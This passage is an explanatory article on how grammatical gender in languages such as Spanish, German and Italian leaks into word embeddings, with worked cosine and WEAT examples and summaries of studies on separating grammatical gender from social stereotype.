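# Grammatical gender as a source of artefacts in word embeddings

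## Grammatical gender and word embeddings

Grammatical gender sorts all the nouns of a language into classes such as masculine and feminine, and these classes can differ between languages. The word for the sun is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) but feminine in German (*die Sonne*), while the word for the moon is feminine in Spanish (*la luna*) but masculine in German (*der Mond*). Grammatical gender also affects word embeddings, which language software often uses to represent words. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a program learns from the words found near a given word in text. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on film and television subtitles. In both Spanish and German, masculine nouns for things lay nearer to words for male people, such as "father",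 and feminine ones nearer to words for female people, such as "mother". A Spanish embedding therefore tends to place the moon nearer to words for women, and a German one nearer to words for men. Anyone who uses embeddings to compare meanings, or to look for sexism in a body of text, has to work out how much of the result comes from grammatical gender.

### Gender classes and agreement

Linguists recognise a gender system by agreement, the rule that articles, adjectives and some verbs take a form matching the noun's gender. Greville Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, shows the test with Russian sentences that say something lay on the table and differ only in their subject. The verb is *ležal* when the subject is a magazine (*žurnal*), *ležala* when it is a book (*kniga*) and *ležalo* when it is a letter (*pis'mo*). Nouns for boys and uncles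 take the same verb form as *žurnal*, which is why grammarians call that class masculine. The noun for "sister" is feminine, like *kniga*, and *pis'mo* is neuter.

The evidence for a noun's gender must come from the words around it. The Russian noun *djadja*, "uncle", is masculine because the words around it take masculine forms, even though it ends in *-a* as many feminine nouns do. A language can also have separate words for males and females without having grammatical gender. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has one word for "boy" and another for "girl", but no other word in the sentence changes to match.

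Languages differ in which parts of the sentence they mark for gender agreement. Spanish marks articles and adjectives, as in *el niño pequeño*, "the small boy", and *la niña pequeña*, "the small girl". *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stanczak, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the German and Polish for "a small dog", *ein kleiner Hund* and *mały pies*. Both nouns are masculine, and both adjectives have masculine forms. Polish has no articles, so only the adjective marks the agreement in the Polish phrase.

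In research on embeddings, a gendered language is one that assigns masculine or feminine gender to nouns for things as well as for people. Spanish, French and Italian have these two classes. German and Polish add a neuter, and in the plural Polish separates groups of men from everything else. English doesn't assign gender to nouns for things, but it distinguishes gender in pronouns (*he*, *she*, *it*) and in a few pairs such as "husband" and "wife". Dutch has two noun classes, common and neuter, but neither corresponds to masculine or feminine. McCurdy and Serbetçi therefore grouped Dutch with English and compared the two with German and Spanish.

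How common gender systems are depends on what one counts. Of the 257 languages in Corbett's table, 145 have no gender and 112 have some form of it:

| Number of genders | Languages |
|---|---|
| None | 145 |
| Two | 50 |
| Three | 26 |
| Four | 12 |
| Five or more | 24 |

That count includes English, because of its pronouns, and also languages whose gender systems have nothing to do with male and female, such as those that separate living things from lifeless ones. Grambank, a database of grammatical features, records more narrowly whether masculine and feminine play any part in a language's noun classes. They do in 410 languages and do not in 1,796, with 177 unknown, so the share is a little under a fifth. The share of speakers is larger, since these languages include Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Russian and Hindi.

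### Which nouns get which gender

For nouns that denote people, gender usually follows sex. A male student in German is *der Student* and a female one is *die Studentin*. Sex is the core of most gender systems, including the French and German ones, according to a passage by Corbett quoted in Grammaticon's *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems*. Inanimate nouns, which denote things or ideas, have no sex to follow. Kannada, a language of southern India, puts nearly all of them in the neuter. Russian spreads them over all three genders, and Corbett's *Systems of Gender Assignment* lists Russian nouns that are close in meaning but differ in gender. A chair (*stul*) is masculine, a stool (*taburetka*) feminine and an armchair (*kreslo*) neuter. Russian even has two words for "car", *avtomobil'* (masculine) and *mašina* (feminine). This is harder to explain by meaning than the genders of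 the sun and the moon, because the same speakers give one object two genders.

Corbett reports that rules based on a noun's form and meaning predict the gender of at least 85% of nouns in the languages that linguists have studied carefully. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) quotes the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who wrote in 1933 that there seemed to be "no practical criterion" for telling the gender of a German, French or Latin noun. Later research found many criteria, often in the form of the word. A Russian noun's pattern of case endings almost determines its gender. In Qafar, a language of Ethiopia and Djibouti, nouns that end in an accented vowel are feminine and nearly all others are masculine, apart from a few nouns for people where sex overrides the rule.

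A speaker can often hear that *mašina* ("car") is feminine, although nothing about a car is feminine. Researchers on embeddings call the gender of inanimate nouns arbitrary in this sense, and *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) explicitly states this as an assumption of its experiments. The assumption mostly holds, but statistical studies have found some relation between the gender of inanimate nouns and their meaning.

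### How a program learns a vector from neighbouring words

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is sauteed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in the same contexts.

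The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. A program goes through a text, looks at a window of, say, four words on either side of each occurrence of "cherry", and notes which words appear there. In a Wikipedia corpus, the textbook's counts for three neighbours run as follows:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

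Each row is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow. The usual measure of how alike two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so that a word does not look similar to everything just because it is frequent. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. "Digital" and "information" have a similarity of 0.996, "cherry" and "information" 0.018. When researchers write that one word is "nearer" to another, they mostly mean that this number is higher. Some papers give cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a smaller value means a closer pair.

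Practical systems replace the long rows of counts with shorter vectors, of 50 to 1,000 numbers. The best-known method is word2vec, a software package from 2013. In the version of it called skip-gram, each word starts with random numbers, and the program then works through the text. When it meets "apricot" next to "jam", it adjusts the two vectors so that their product rises. It also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, "Tolstoy" for instance, and adjusts those so that their product with "apricot" falls. For a target word with vector *w*, a real neighbour *c* and *k* random words *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, the quantity the program tries to make small is

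$$L=-\Big[\log\sigma(c\cdot w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-n_i\cdot w)\Big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here σ turns a product of two vectors into a probability that the words are real neighbours. After millions of such steps, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The program uses no dictionary or grammar. It treats an article like any other neighbour, so the *la* before *luna* helps shape the vector for *luna*, just as a nearby *noche*, "night", does.

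Word2vec and the later method fastText both produce static embeddings, which give each word form one fixed vector. Many studies of gendered languages use fastText because ready-made vectors exist for 157 languages. FastText builds a word's vector partly from short strings of letters inside the word, so the word's spelling, including its ending, directly affects the vector.

A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes separately for a word in each sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* on masked language models, use the example of BERT, which is trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides. They reproduce a map of BERT's vectors for "die" in many English and German sentences. The English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article fall into separate clusters. A static embedding trained on the same mixture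 of text would have a single vector for all three.

Cosine similarity is harder to interpret for contextual vectors because they tend to point in much the same direction, so two words picked at random can have a cosine close to 1. Jurafsky and Martin describe the common remedy of subtracting the average vector and rescaling each dimension before comparing vectors. Most of the foundational experiments on grammatical gender, up to about 2022, used static embeddings, so this problem did not affect them.

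### Grammar, sex and stereotype in the same vector

A vector can be "feminine" in several senses. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) distinguish grammatical gender from two kinds of semantic gender in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*.

The Spanish word *sopa* ("soup") is grammatically feminine. Its gender determines the form of the articles and adjectives used with it, as in *la sopa*, but does not reflect any property of soup.

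A hen is female and a rooster is male, so a vector for "hen" that leaned towards female words would correctly reflect the sex of the referent, the creature the word stands for. This applies in English as much as in Spanish. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan call it "gender identity", which is an odd term for animals, but the distinction is clear enough.

Word embeddings also reflect social stereotypes. In English embeddings, career words such as "business" and "executive" lie nearer to male words, and family words lie nearer to female ones. McCurdy and Serbetçi call this topical gender bias. The association comes from what people write about men and women, not from the words' definitions or English grammar. Psychologists find a similar association with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories.

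Grammatical gender, the referent's sex and stereotype can all affect the same word's vector. Spanish *fuerza*, "strength", is a feminine noun for a trait stereotypically associated with men, so grammar and stereotype should pull its vector in opposite directions. For nouns that refer to people, the influences often pull in the same direction. *Enfermera*, a female nurse, is grammatically feminine, refers to a woman and names an occupation stereotypically associated with women, so a lean towards "mother" in its vector could come from any of the three. To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers therefore use inanimate nouns, whose referents have no sex, and compare languages that give the same thing different genders. If the word for "moon" leans female in Spanish, where it is feminine, and male in German, where it is masculine, a shared stereotype is an unlikely explanation.

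McCurdy and Serbetçi used the word "artefact" only for the grammatical effect. When they replaced the words of the training text with their dictionary forms, which removed most marks of gender, the effect largely disappeared. They concluded that the vectors had recorded the behaviour of function words such as articles, and no valid information about meaning. The same treatment would not remove the female meaning of *hen*. The link between men and careers may be unwelcome, but it reflects something that the writers of the text expressed. More recently, *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) attributes the grammatical signal to the same source, and treats that signal as interference in the measurement of social bias.

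The label "artefact" is open to dispute for two reasons. First, some psychologists hold that a noun's gender influences how speakers think about the thing it names. If so, part of the association would belong to the noun's meaning, but attempts to repeat their best-known experiment have failed. Second, the label is fair when the vectors are used to measure meaning or prejudice, but a program that has to write correct Spanish needs the information that *luna* is feminine to choose the right article. For that purpose, the information is not an error. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan describe a 2019 method in which Zhou and colleagues deliberately left grammatical gender in the vectors of inanimate nouns and removed only the part that resembled semantic gender.

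## How agreement puts a noun's gender into its vector

The Italian nouns *viaggio* ("journey") and *gita* ("trip", usually a short one) are close in meaning, but *viaggio* is masculine and *gita* is feminine, so the words around them differ. "Long" is *lungo* next to *viaggio* and *lunga* next to *gita*, and the participle "lasted" is *durato* or *durata*. Word2vec treats *lungo* and *lunga* as two separate words, just like "long" and "cheap". Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, use this pair to explain why nouns of the same gender end up with similar vectors. In their Italian embedding, most of the ten nearest neighbours of *gita* are feminine words, and *viaggio* is not among the ten. In English, "journey" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip".

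Words for women take the same feminine forms. The article *la* appears in both *la donna* ("the woman") and *la gita* ("the trip"), but it reflects a person's sex in the first and only a grammatical convention in the second. Gonen and colleagues measured the effect by subtracting the vector for *lei* ("she") from the vector for *lui* ("he") and scoring other words along the resulting direction. The masculine noun *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073, and the feminine noun *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079. On the equivalent English scale, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but *zuppa* is nearly as far towards "she" as "nurse" is.

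### A worked example

Suppose a program counts four kinds of neighbouring word for each of three nouns: masculine forms such as *il* and *lungo*, feminine forms such as *la* and *lunga*, words about travel, and words about food.

| | Masculine forms | Feminine forms | Travel words | Food words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *viaggio* (journey, m.) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| *gita* (trip, f.) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
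| *zuppa* (soup, f.) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Each row has length √(36 + 64) = 10, so the cosine of two rows is their dot product divided by 100. *Viaggio* and *gita* overlap only in the travel column, so their cosine is 8 × 8 / 100 = 0.64. *Gita* and *zuppa* overlap only in the feminine column, so their cosine is 6 × 6 / 100 = 0.36, although trips and soup are unrelated. *Viaggio* and *zuppa* don't overlap, so their cosine is 0.

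Merging the two gender columns, as if Italian had a single form of each article and adjective, turns both *viaggio* ("journey") and *gita* ("trip") into (6, 8, 0) and raises their cosine to 1. *Zuppa* ("soup") becomes (6, 0, 8) and has a cosine of 0.36 with each of them. Agreement had therefore made the two near-synonyms less similar, and had made *zuppa* more similar to *gita* than to *viaggio*.

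The link to anchor words arises in the same way. Add a fifth column for words about people, and give *donna* ("woman") 6 feminine forms and 8 people words, and *uomo* ("man") 6 masculine forms and 8 people words. Their cosines with the three nouns are:

| | *donna* | *uomo* |
|---|---|---|
| *viaggio* | 0 | 0.36 |
| *gita* | 0.36 | 0 |
| *zuppa* | 0.36 | 0 |

*Gita* is now nearer to "woman" and *viaggio* nearer to "man", although neither noun shares a topical neighbour with either word. This can happen even if *donna* and *gita* never occur in the same sentence. Merging the gender columns again makes all six values 0.36 and removes the difference between women and men.

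In real vectors the effect is smaller, because many of a noun's neighbouring words do not agree with it. Gonen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from a standard list. Italian pairs with the same gender averaged 0.442, and pairs with different genders averaged 0.385. For the English translations of the same pairs, the averages were 0.424 and 0.415. The gap is about 0.06 in Italian and 0.01 in English, where grammatical gender can't be the cause.

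### From counts to trained vectors

Skip-gram doesn't store counts but adjusts its vectors step by step. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these adjustments would settle. For a word *w* and a neighbour *c*, they collected every part of the training objective that depends on the pair:

$$\ell(w,c)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-w\cdot c)$$

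Here #(*w*,*c*) is the number of times *c* occurs near *w*, #(*w*) and #(*c*) are the totals for each word, |*D*| is the number of all word-neighbour pairs in the text, and *k* is the number of random words per real neighbour. The first term grows when the product is high, and the second grows when it is low. They balance where the slope is zero, and since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = *e*ˣ, that point is

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

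The logarithm of the fraction is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often.

PMI shows why gendered articles matter more than English "the". In the example with five nouns there are 70 pairs, 14 for each noun, and 18 of the 70 involve feminine forms. The PMI of *gita* with feminine forms is log(6 × 70 / (14 × 18)), or about 0.51. When masculine and feminine forms are merged, the single column of articles and adjectives has 30 counts, and the PMI is log(6 × 70 / (14 × 30)) = log 1 = 0. An article that accompanies all nouns equally does not help distinguish them, but *la* accompanies only some nouns, including the words for women.

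The absence of *il* beside feminine nouns also affects their vectors. The random draws favour frequent words, so the program often draws *il* for *gita* and pushes the two apart. Levy and Goldberg note that one can usually ignore such negative associations for similarity of meaning, but that grammatical similarity is an exception. They give the example of verbs, which all share a strong negative association with a preceding article or other determiner. Feminine nouns share a similar negative association with *il*.

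The formula is exact only when the vectors are long enough to fit every pair, a condition that *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) also states. In practice they are too short. On English Wikipedia with *k* = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that skip-gram missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. When the vectors cannot fit every pair, errors on frequent pairs worsen the objective more than errors on rare ones, and few pairs are as frequent as a common noun and its article.

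Recent theory also suggests that word vectors should encode gender. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that a normalized table of co-occurrences closely approximates the PMI table. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), a word2vec embedding with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* strongest patterns in such a table (its top eigenvectors). Gender divides all the nouns of a language, so it should be one of the stronger patterns, which would explain why even short vectors preserve it.

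This account has one gap, because the formula fixes the product of *gita* with *la* but not the similarity of *gita* and *donna*. If both nouns must have a high product with *la*, *una* and *lunga* and a low one with *il* and *lungo*, it seems natural that their vectors would share a component. But Levy and Goldberg write that they know of no formal proof that skip-gram brings words with similar contexts together. The evidence that it does is experimental.

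### Window size and frequent words

How much gender gets into the vectors depends on which neighbours the program looks at. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat (2020), in *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender*, tested this in Swedish, which has a common and a neuter gender. Swedish therefore can't show a link to men or women, but it does show where information about a noun's class comes from. They made 50-dimensional vectors from windows of different sizes and trained a small neural network to guess the gender of nouns it had not seen. About 71% of the 21,162 nouns in the study have common gender, so a program that always guesses "common" is right about 71% of the time. The network's accuracy, in per cent, was:

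| Words in window | Before the noun only | On each side | After the noun only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 70.9 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 74.5 | 69.5 |

The network predicted a Swedish noun's gender best from the single word before it. When given only the words after the noun, it recognised about 2% of the neuter nouns. Swedish articles and adjectives come before the noun, and a wider window also includes words that agree with other nouns in the sentence. In Italian, the words after the noun would probably help too, because participles and many adjectives follow it.

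Word2vec gives extra influence to close neighbours even when the window is wide. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) explains that the program picks a window size at random for each word, from 1 to the maximum. With a maximum of five, it always uses the adjacent word but uses the fifth word only a fifth of the time. Users often choose the window for reasons unrelated to gender. According to *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (2020), small windows bring out words with a similar function and large ones bring out words on a similar topic. Judging by the Swedish results, choosing a small window may also bring in more grammatical gender.

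Another setting seems at first to work against the effect. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a step that randomly deletes frequent words from the training text. Their reason was that the program learns a lot from seeing "France" near "Paris" but little from seeing "France" near "the", since nearly every word occurs near "the". It deletes each occurrence of a word with frequency *f* with probability

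$$P=1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f}}$$

where the threshold *t* is typically around 0.00001. An article that makes up 2% of a text would lose about 98% of its occurrences. An adjective form that accounts for one word in 20,000 would lose about 55%.

This thins out the articles without making them less informative. The deletions are random, so the remaining occurrences of *la* still go with feminine nouns. #(*w*,*c*) and #(*c*) shrink in the same proportion, so the PMI of *gita* with *la* changes little. The pair does lose some of its weight in training, but adjectives and participles, which also agree with the noun, keep more of theirs.

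### The second route, through spelling

So far the program has learned only from neighbouring words. FastText also uses the letters inside a word. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, describe how it marks the beginning and end of each word, cuts the word into overlapping strings of three to six characters, and learns a vector for each string. The vector for the word is the sum of these, plus one for the word as a whole. The score for a word *w* with a neighbour *c* is then

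$$s(w,c)=\sum_{g\in G_w} z_g\cdot v_c$$

where *G*_w is the set of strings in the word, *z*_g is the vector for a string and *v*_c is the vector for the neighbour.

The end mark counts as a character, so the shortest ending that fastText stores has two letters. It has no vector for final *-a* alone, but it has one for final *-ta*, which *gita* shares with *durata* and *carta* ("paper"), and another for the *-pa* of *zuppa*. Whenever *gita* occurs near *la*, the program adjusts the vector for *-ta* along with the others that make up *gita*. Endings in *-a* occur mostly near feminine words and endings in *-o* near masculine ones, so the vector of a rare noun in *-ta* leans feminine even if the noun hardly ever occurs with an article in the training text. FastText can even build a vector for a word that never occurred there, and that vector will reflect the gender that the word's ending suggests.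 The feminine noun *mano* ("hand") has an ending that suggests masculine gender, which conflicts with its agreement.

The results of Bojanowski and colleagues fit this account, although they did not test for gender. They used analogy questions of the form "A is to B as C is to ...". In Italian, the strings of letters raised accuracy on grammatical questions from 51.5% to 62.7% compared with ordinary skip-gram, while accuracy on questions about meaning stayed at 52.3%. In German, accuracy on grammatical questions rose from 44.5% to 56.4%, but accuracy on questions about meaning fell from 66.5% to 62.3%. Their settings also delete fewer occurrences of frequent words. With a threshold of 0.0001, an article that makes up 2% of the text keeps about 7% of its occurrences instead of 2%.

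The ready-made vectors for 157 languages come from a variant called CBOW, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) describes a version that also uses strings of letters and gives each position in the window its own weight. In principle, these weights let the model treat the word just before a noun differently from a word three places away, which may help it pick up articles. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained a simple linear classifier on the vectors of inanimate nouns in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and it identified the nouns' gender with an average accuracy of 96%.

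Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, tested how much of this depends on articles. They trained fastText on Swedish Wikipedia, and a classifier predicted the gender of nouns from the vectors with 91.4% accuracy. When they deleted all articles before training, accuracy fell to 85.6%. With stemmed text, in which a program had cut off word endings, it was 84.7%, though they suspect that stemming also made the vectors worse in general. Always guessing the more common gender would give about 70%, so the classifier kept most of its advantage over that baseline. Possible reasons are that deleting articles leaves the adjectives in place, that fastText can still use what remains of a noun's spelling, and that Swedish nouns for people mostly have common gender, so meaning also helps.

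### Separating the noun from its context

Katharina Kann's *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* offers a cleaner test because it examines nouns that do not denote people or animals and uses word2vec, which ignores spelling. Kann wanted to find out whether gender affects how speakers describe things, but her design also shows where the gender in a vector comes from. She trained word2vec on four versions of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages. The first version kept all word forms. The second was fully lemmatized, so that Spanish *la llave bonita*, "the pretty key", became *el llave bonito*. In the third she lemmatized only the nouns, and in the fourth only the other words. If gender comes from the context, it should remain in the nouns' vectors when only the nouns are lemmatized and disappear when only the other words are.

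Kann first trained a neural network to predict whether a noun was masculine or feminine, leaving out neuter nouns. She tested it on words held out of training, such as "eye", "lake" and "circle". With the context words intact, the network beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points, and all the differences were significant. With the context words lemmatized, it rarely beat that baseline, and never significantly. The pattern was the same whether or not the nouns themselves were lemmatized.

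Her second test looked for a single gender dimension. She rotated the vector space so that one coordinate would be as similar as possible for nouns of the same gender and as different as possible for nouns of different genders. A rotation leaves all the cosines unchanged, so it adds no information. On nouns that had played no part in finding the rotation, she then calculated the rank correlation between this coordinate and the actual gender:

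| Language | All word forms | Only nouns lemmatized | Only context lemmatized | All lemmatized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Hebrew | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Italian | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Polish | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Romanian | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Slovak | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
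| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The Spanish rank correlation of 0.85 is close to the maximum. Because gender has only two values, even a perfect separation of equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns gives a correlation of only 0.87. Lemmatizing the nouns changes the correlation very little, but lemmatizing their context lowers it to 0.23. Without lemmatization, the five nouns at the feminine end of the scale, such as *estrella* ("star") and *isla* ("island"), are all feminine, and the five at the masculine end are all masculine. When both the nouns and their context are lemmatized, the nouns at the feminine end include the masculine *labio* ("lip") and *ángulo* ("angle").

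Kann reports that no correlation in the two columns with lemmatized context differs significantly from zero, while most in the other two columns do. For Spanish, then, only the two values of 0.85 count as evidence of gender, not the 0.23 or 0.07. The Russian value of 0.42 is harder to attribute to chance. A correlation of that size would normally be significant with about two dozen nouns, and her list has more than two hundred concepts, half of them for testing. Some gender may have remained in the Russian text, perhaps because of lemmatizer mistakes, or the nouns' meanings may have been enough to predict their gender.

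The results also show that articles aren't essential. Russian and Slovak have none, yet their correlations with all word forms are 0.79 and 0.83, so adjectives and verbs must be enough. McCurdy and Serbetçi, who lemmatized their whole text at once, attributed the effect to function words such as articles, which is too narrow an explanation for these two languages.

Polish is the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 when all word forms are intact. Kann doesn't explain why. The lack of articles can't be the reason, given the results for Russian and Slovak, which also lack them. Polish adjectives and past-tense verbs also agree with the noun much as they do in those languages. Kann doesn't report that the neural network failed on Polish, so the vectors may contain gender information that the search for a single dimension missed. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan tested fastText vectors and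 found an average accuracy of 96% over five languages, so accuracy for Polish was at least about 80%. Those vectors also draw on spelling, so this result doesn't show whether agreement alone would have been enough. A problem with the Polish data or with fitting the dimension seems more likely than a difference in how Polish agreement works.

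## Measuring the association and comparing it with a social stereotype

Kann's neural network could show that a noun's vector contains its gender, but not whether gender brings the noun closer to words for men or women, or how strong that effect is compared with an ordinary stereotype. Most researchers measure this association with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced it as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, using cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

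### The steps of WEAT

WEAT needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two lists of anchor words, *A* and *B*. To look for a grammatical gender association, a researcher can put masculine nouns for things in *X*, feminine ones in *Y*, words such as "father" and "son" in *A*, and words such as "mother" and "daughter" in *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score, which is its average cosine with the male anchor words minus its average cosine with the female ones:

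$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word lies nearer to the male words. The test statistic *S* is the sum of the scores in one target list minus the sum in the other:

$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The effect size *d* uses averages instead of sums and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

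$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

Suppose the masculine Spanish nouns *sol* ("sun") and *libro* ("book") score 0.05 and 0.03, and the feminine nouns *luna* ("moon") and *mesa* ("table") both score −0.04. The test statistic is 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16. The two averages are 0.04 and −0.04, so the gap between them is 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.041, so *d* is about 1.97.

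A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way and calculates *S* for each split. Four nouns allow six splits:

| Nouns in the first list | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| *sol*, *libro* | 0.16 |
| *sol*, *luna* | 0.02 |
| *sol*, *mesa* | 0.02 |
| *libro*, *luna* | −0.02 |
| *libro*, *mesa* | −0.02 |
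| *luna*, *mesa* | −0.16 |

Of the six possible splits, only the real one gives a difference as large as 0.16, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe *p* in words as the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, but their formula counts only larger differences, which would make *p* zero here. Four nouns are too few for either value to mean much. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 possible splits, and the choice between the two definitions hardly affects *p*.

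### What the effect size leaves out

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large, so 1.97 looks enormous. But WEAT's effect size has a ceiling. If the target lists are equally long, Δ is the gap between their averages and *v* is the average variance within a list, then the variance of all the scores together is Δ²/4 + *v*, and

$$d=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2/4+v}}$$

If all the masculine nouns had one score and all the feminine nouns had another, *v* would be zero and *d* would be exactly 2 (or −2). Schröder, Schulz and colleagues prove in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) that *d* can't go beyond these values when the lists are equally long. When *d* is 1.9, the lists hardly overlap, because the gap between their mean scores is about six times the standard deviation within a list. The gap is 2.7 times the standard deviation when *d*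 is 1.6, and only 1.2 times when *d* is 1.0.

The effect size *d* doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all four scores in the example by ten shrinks the gap from 0.08 to 0.008 but leaves *d* at 1.97. A high value therefore shows that grammatical gender shifts the nouns consistently, but not that it shifts them far. For the same reason, *d* can't rank languages, because a language in which gender shifts nouns further but less evenly can get the lower value. Schröder and colleagues found a similar problem with English job titles in DistilBERT, a small contextual model, and concluded that WEAT can confirm a bias but can't quantify it. One selection of titles separated stereotypically male jobs from female ones more clearly than another, yet had a lower effect size.

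The definition of *d* varies slightly. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which for four words means dividing by three instead of four before taking the square root. With this definition, the same four nouns have an effect size of 1.71, and the maximum for lists of this length is 1.73.

Very short lists make the effect size meaningless. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show that with one word in each target list, *d* is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities are. In their example, "door" leans male compared with "curtain" if the anchor words are "masculine" and "feminine", but female if they are "man" and "woman". They call both results highly significant, with a *p*-value of zero, but it is zero because the formula leaves out the observed split. Two words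 allow only two splits, so counting the observed split would give a *p*-value of one half. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan set a minimum of eight words per list in response to this criticism, although some of the lists of first names in their appendix have only five.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that the frequency of the anchor words affects the score. In word2vec, frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. A noun equally associated with a male and a female anchor word can therefore get a nonzero score if one anchor is much more frequent than the other. English "man" and "woman" are frequent enough for this to go unnoticed, but anyone translating the lists into another language should recheck the counts.

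The test statistic *S* keeps the scale of the cosines, which *d* discards, but it grows with the length of the lists. Twice as many nouns with the same scores would double *S* from 0.16 to 0.32. Average scores avoid this but are still hard to compare between embeddings, because the highest score a word can reach depends on how far apart the male and female anchor words are. For this reason, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) measures gender associations in 12 models, from word2vec to recent commercial embeddings, but compares these associations only within each model.

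### Grammar and stereotype in film subtitles

McCurdy and Serbetçi presented their experiment at a workshop in 2017 and posted it online in 2020. They used 5,700 subtitle files that existed in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, so the training text for all four languages came from the same films and programmes. The text for each language contained between 2.6 and 2.9 million words. They trained ten CBOW word2vec embeddings per language and averaged the results.

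They then ran WEAT twice with the same male and female anchor words. The first run compared career words with family words, to look for a topical gender bias. The second compared masculine with feminine nouns for objects, which they chose because the nouns have opposite genders in German and Spanish. McCurdy and Serbetçi obtained these averages:

| Comparison | Language | Test statistic | Effect size | *p*-value |
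|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family words | English | 0.61 | 1.6 | < 0.01 |
| | Dutch | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| | German | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| | Spanish | 0.13 | 1.0 (doubtful) | > 0.3 |
| Masculine and feminine objects | German | 2.62 | 1.9 | < 0.01 |
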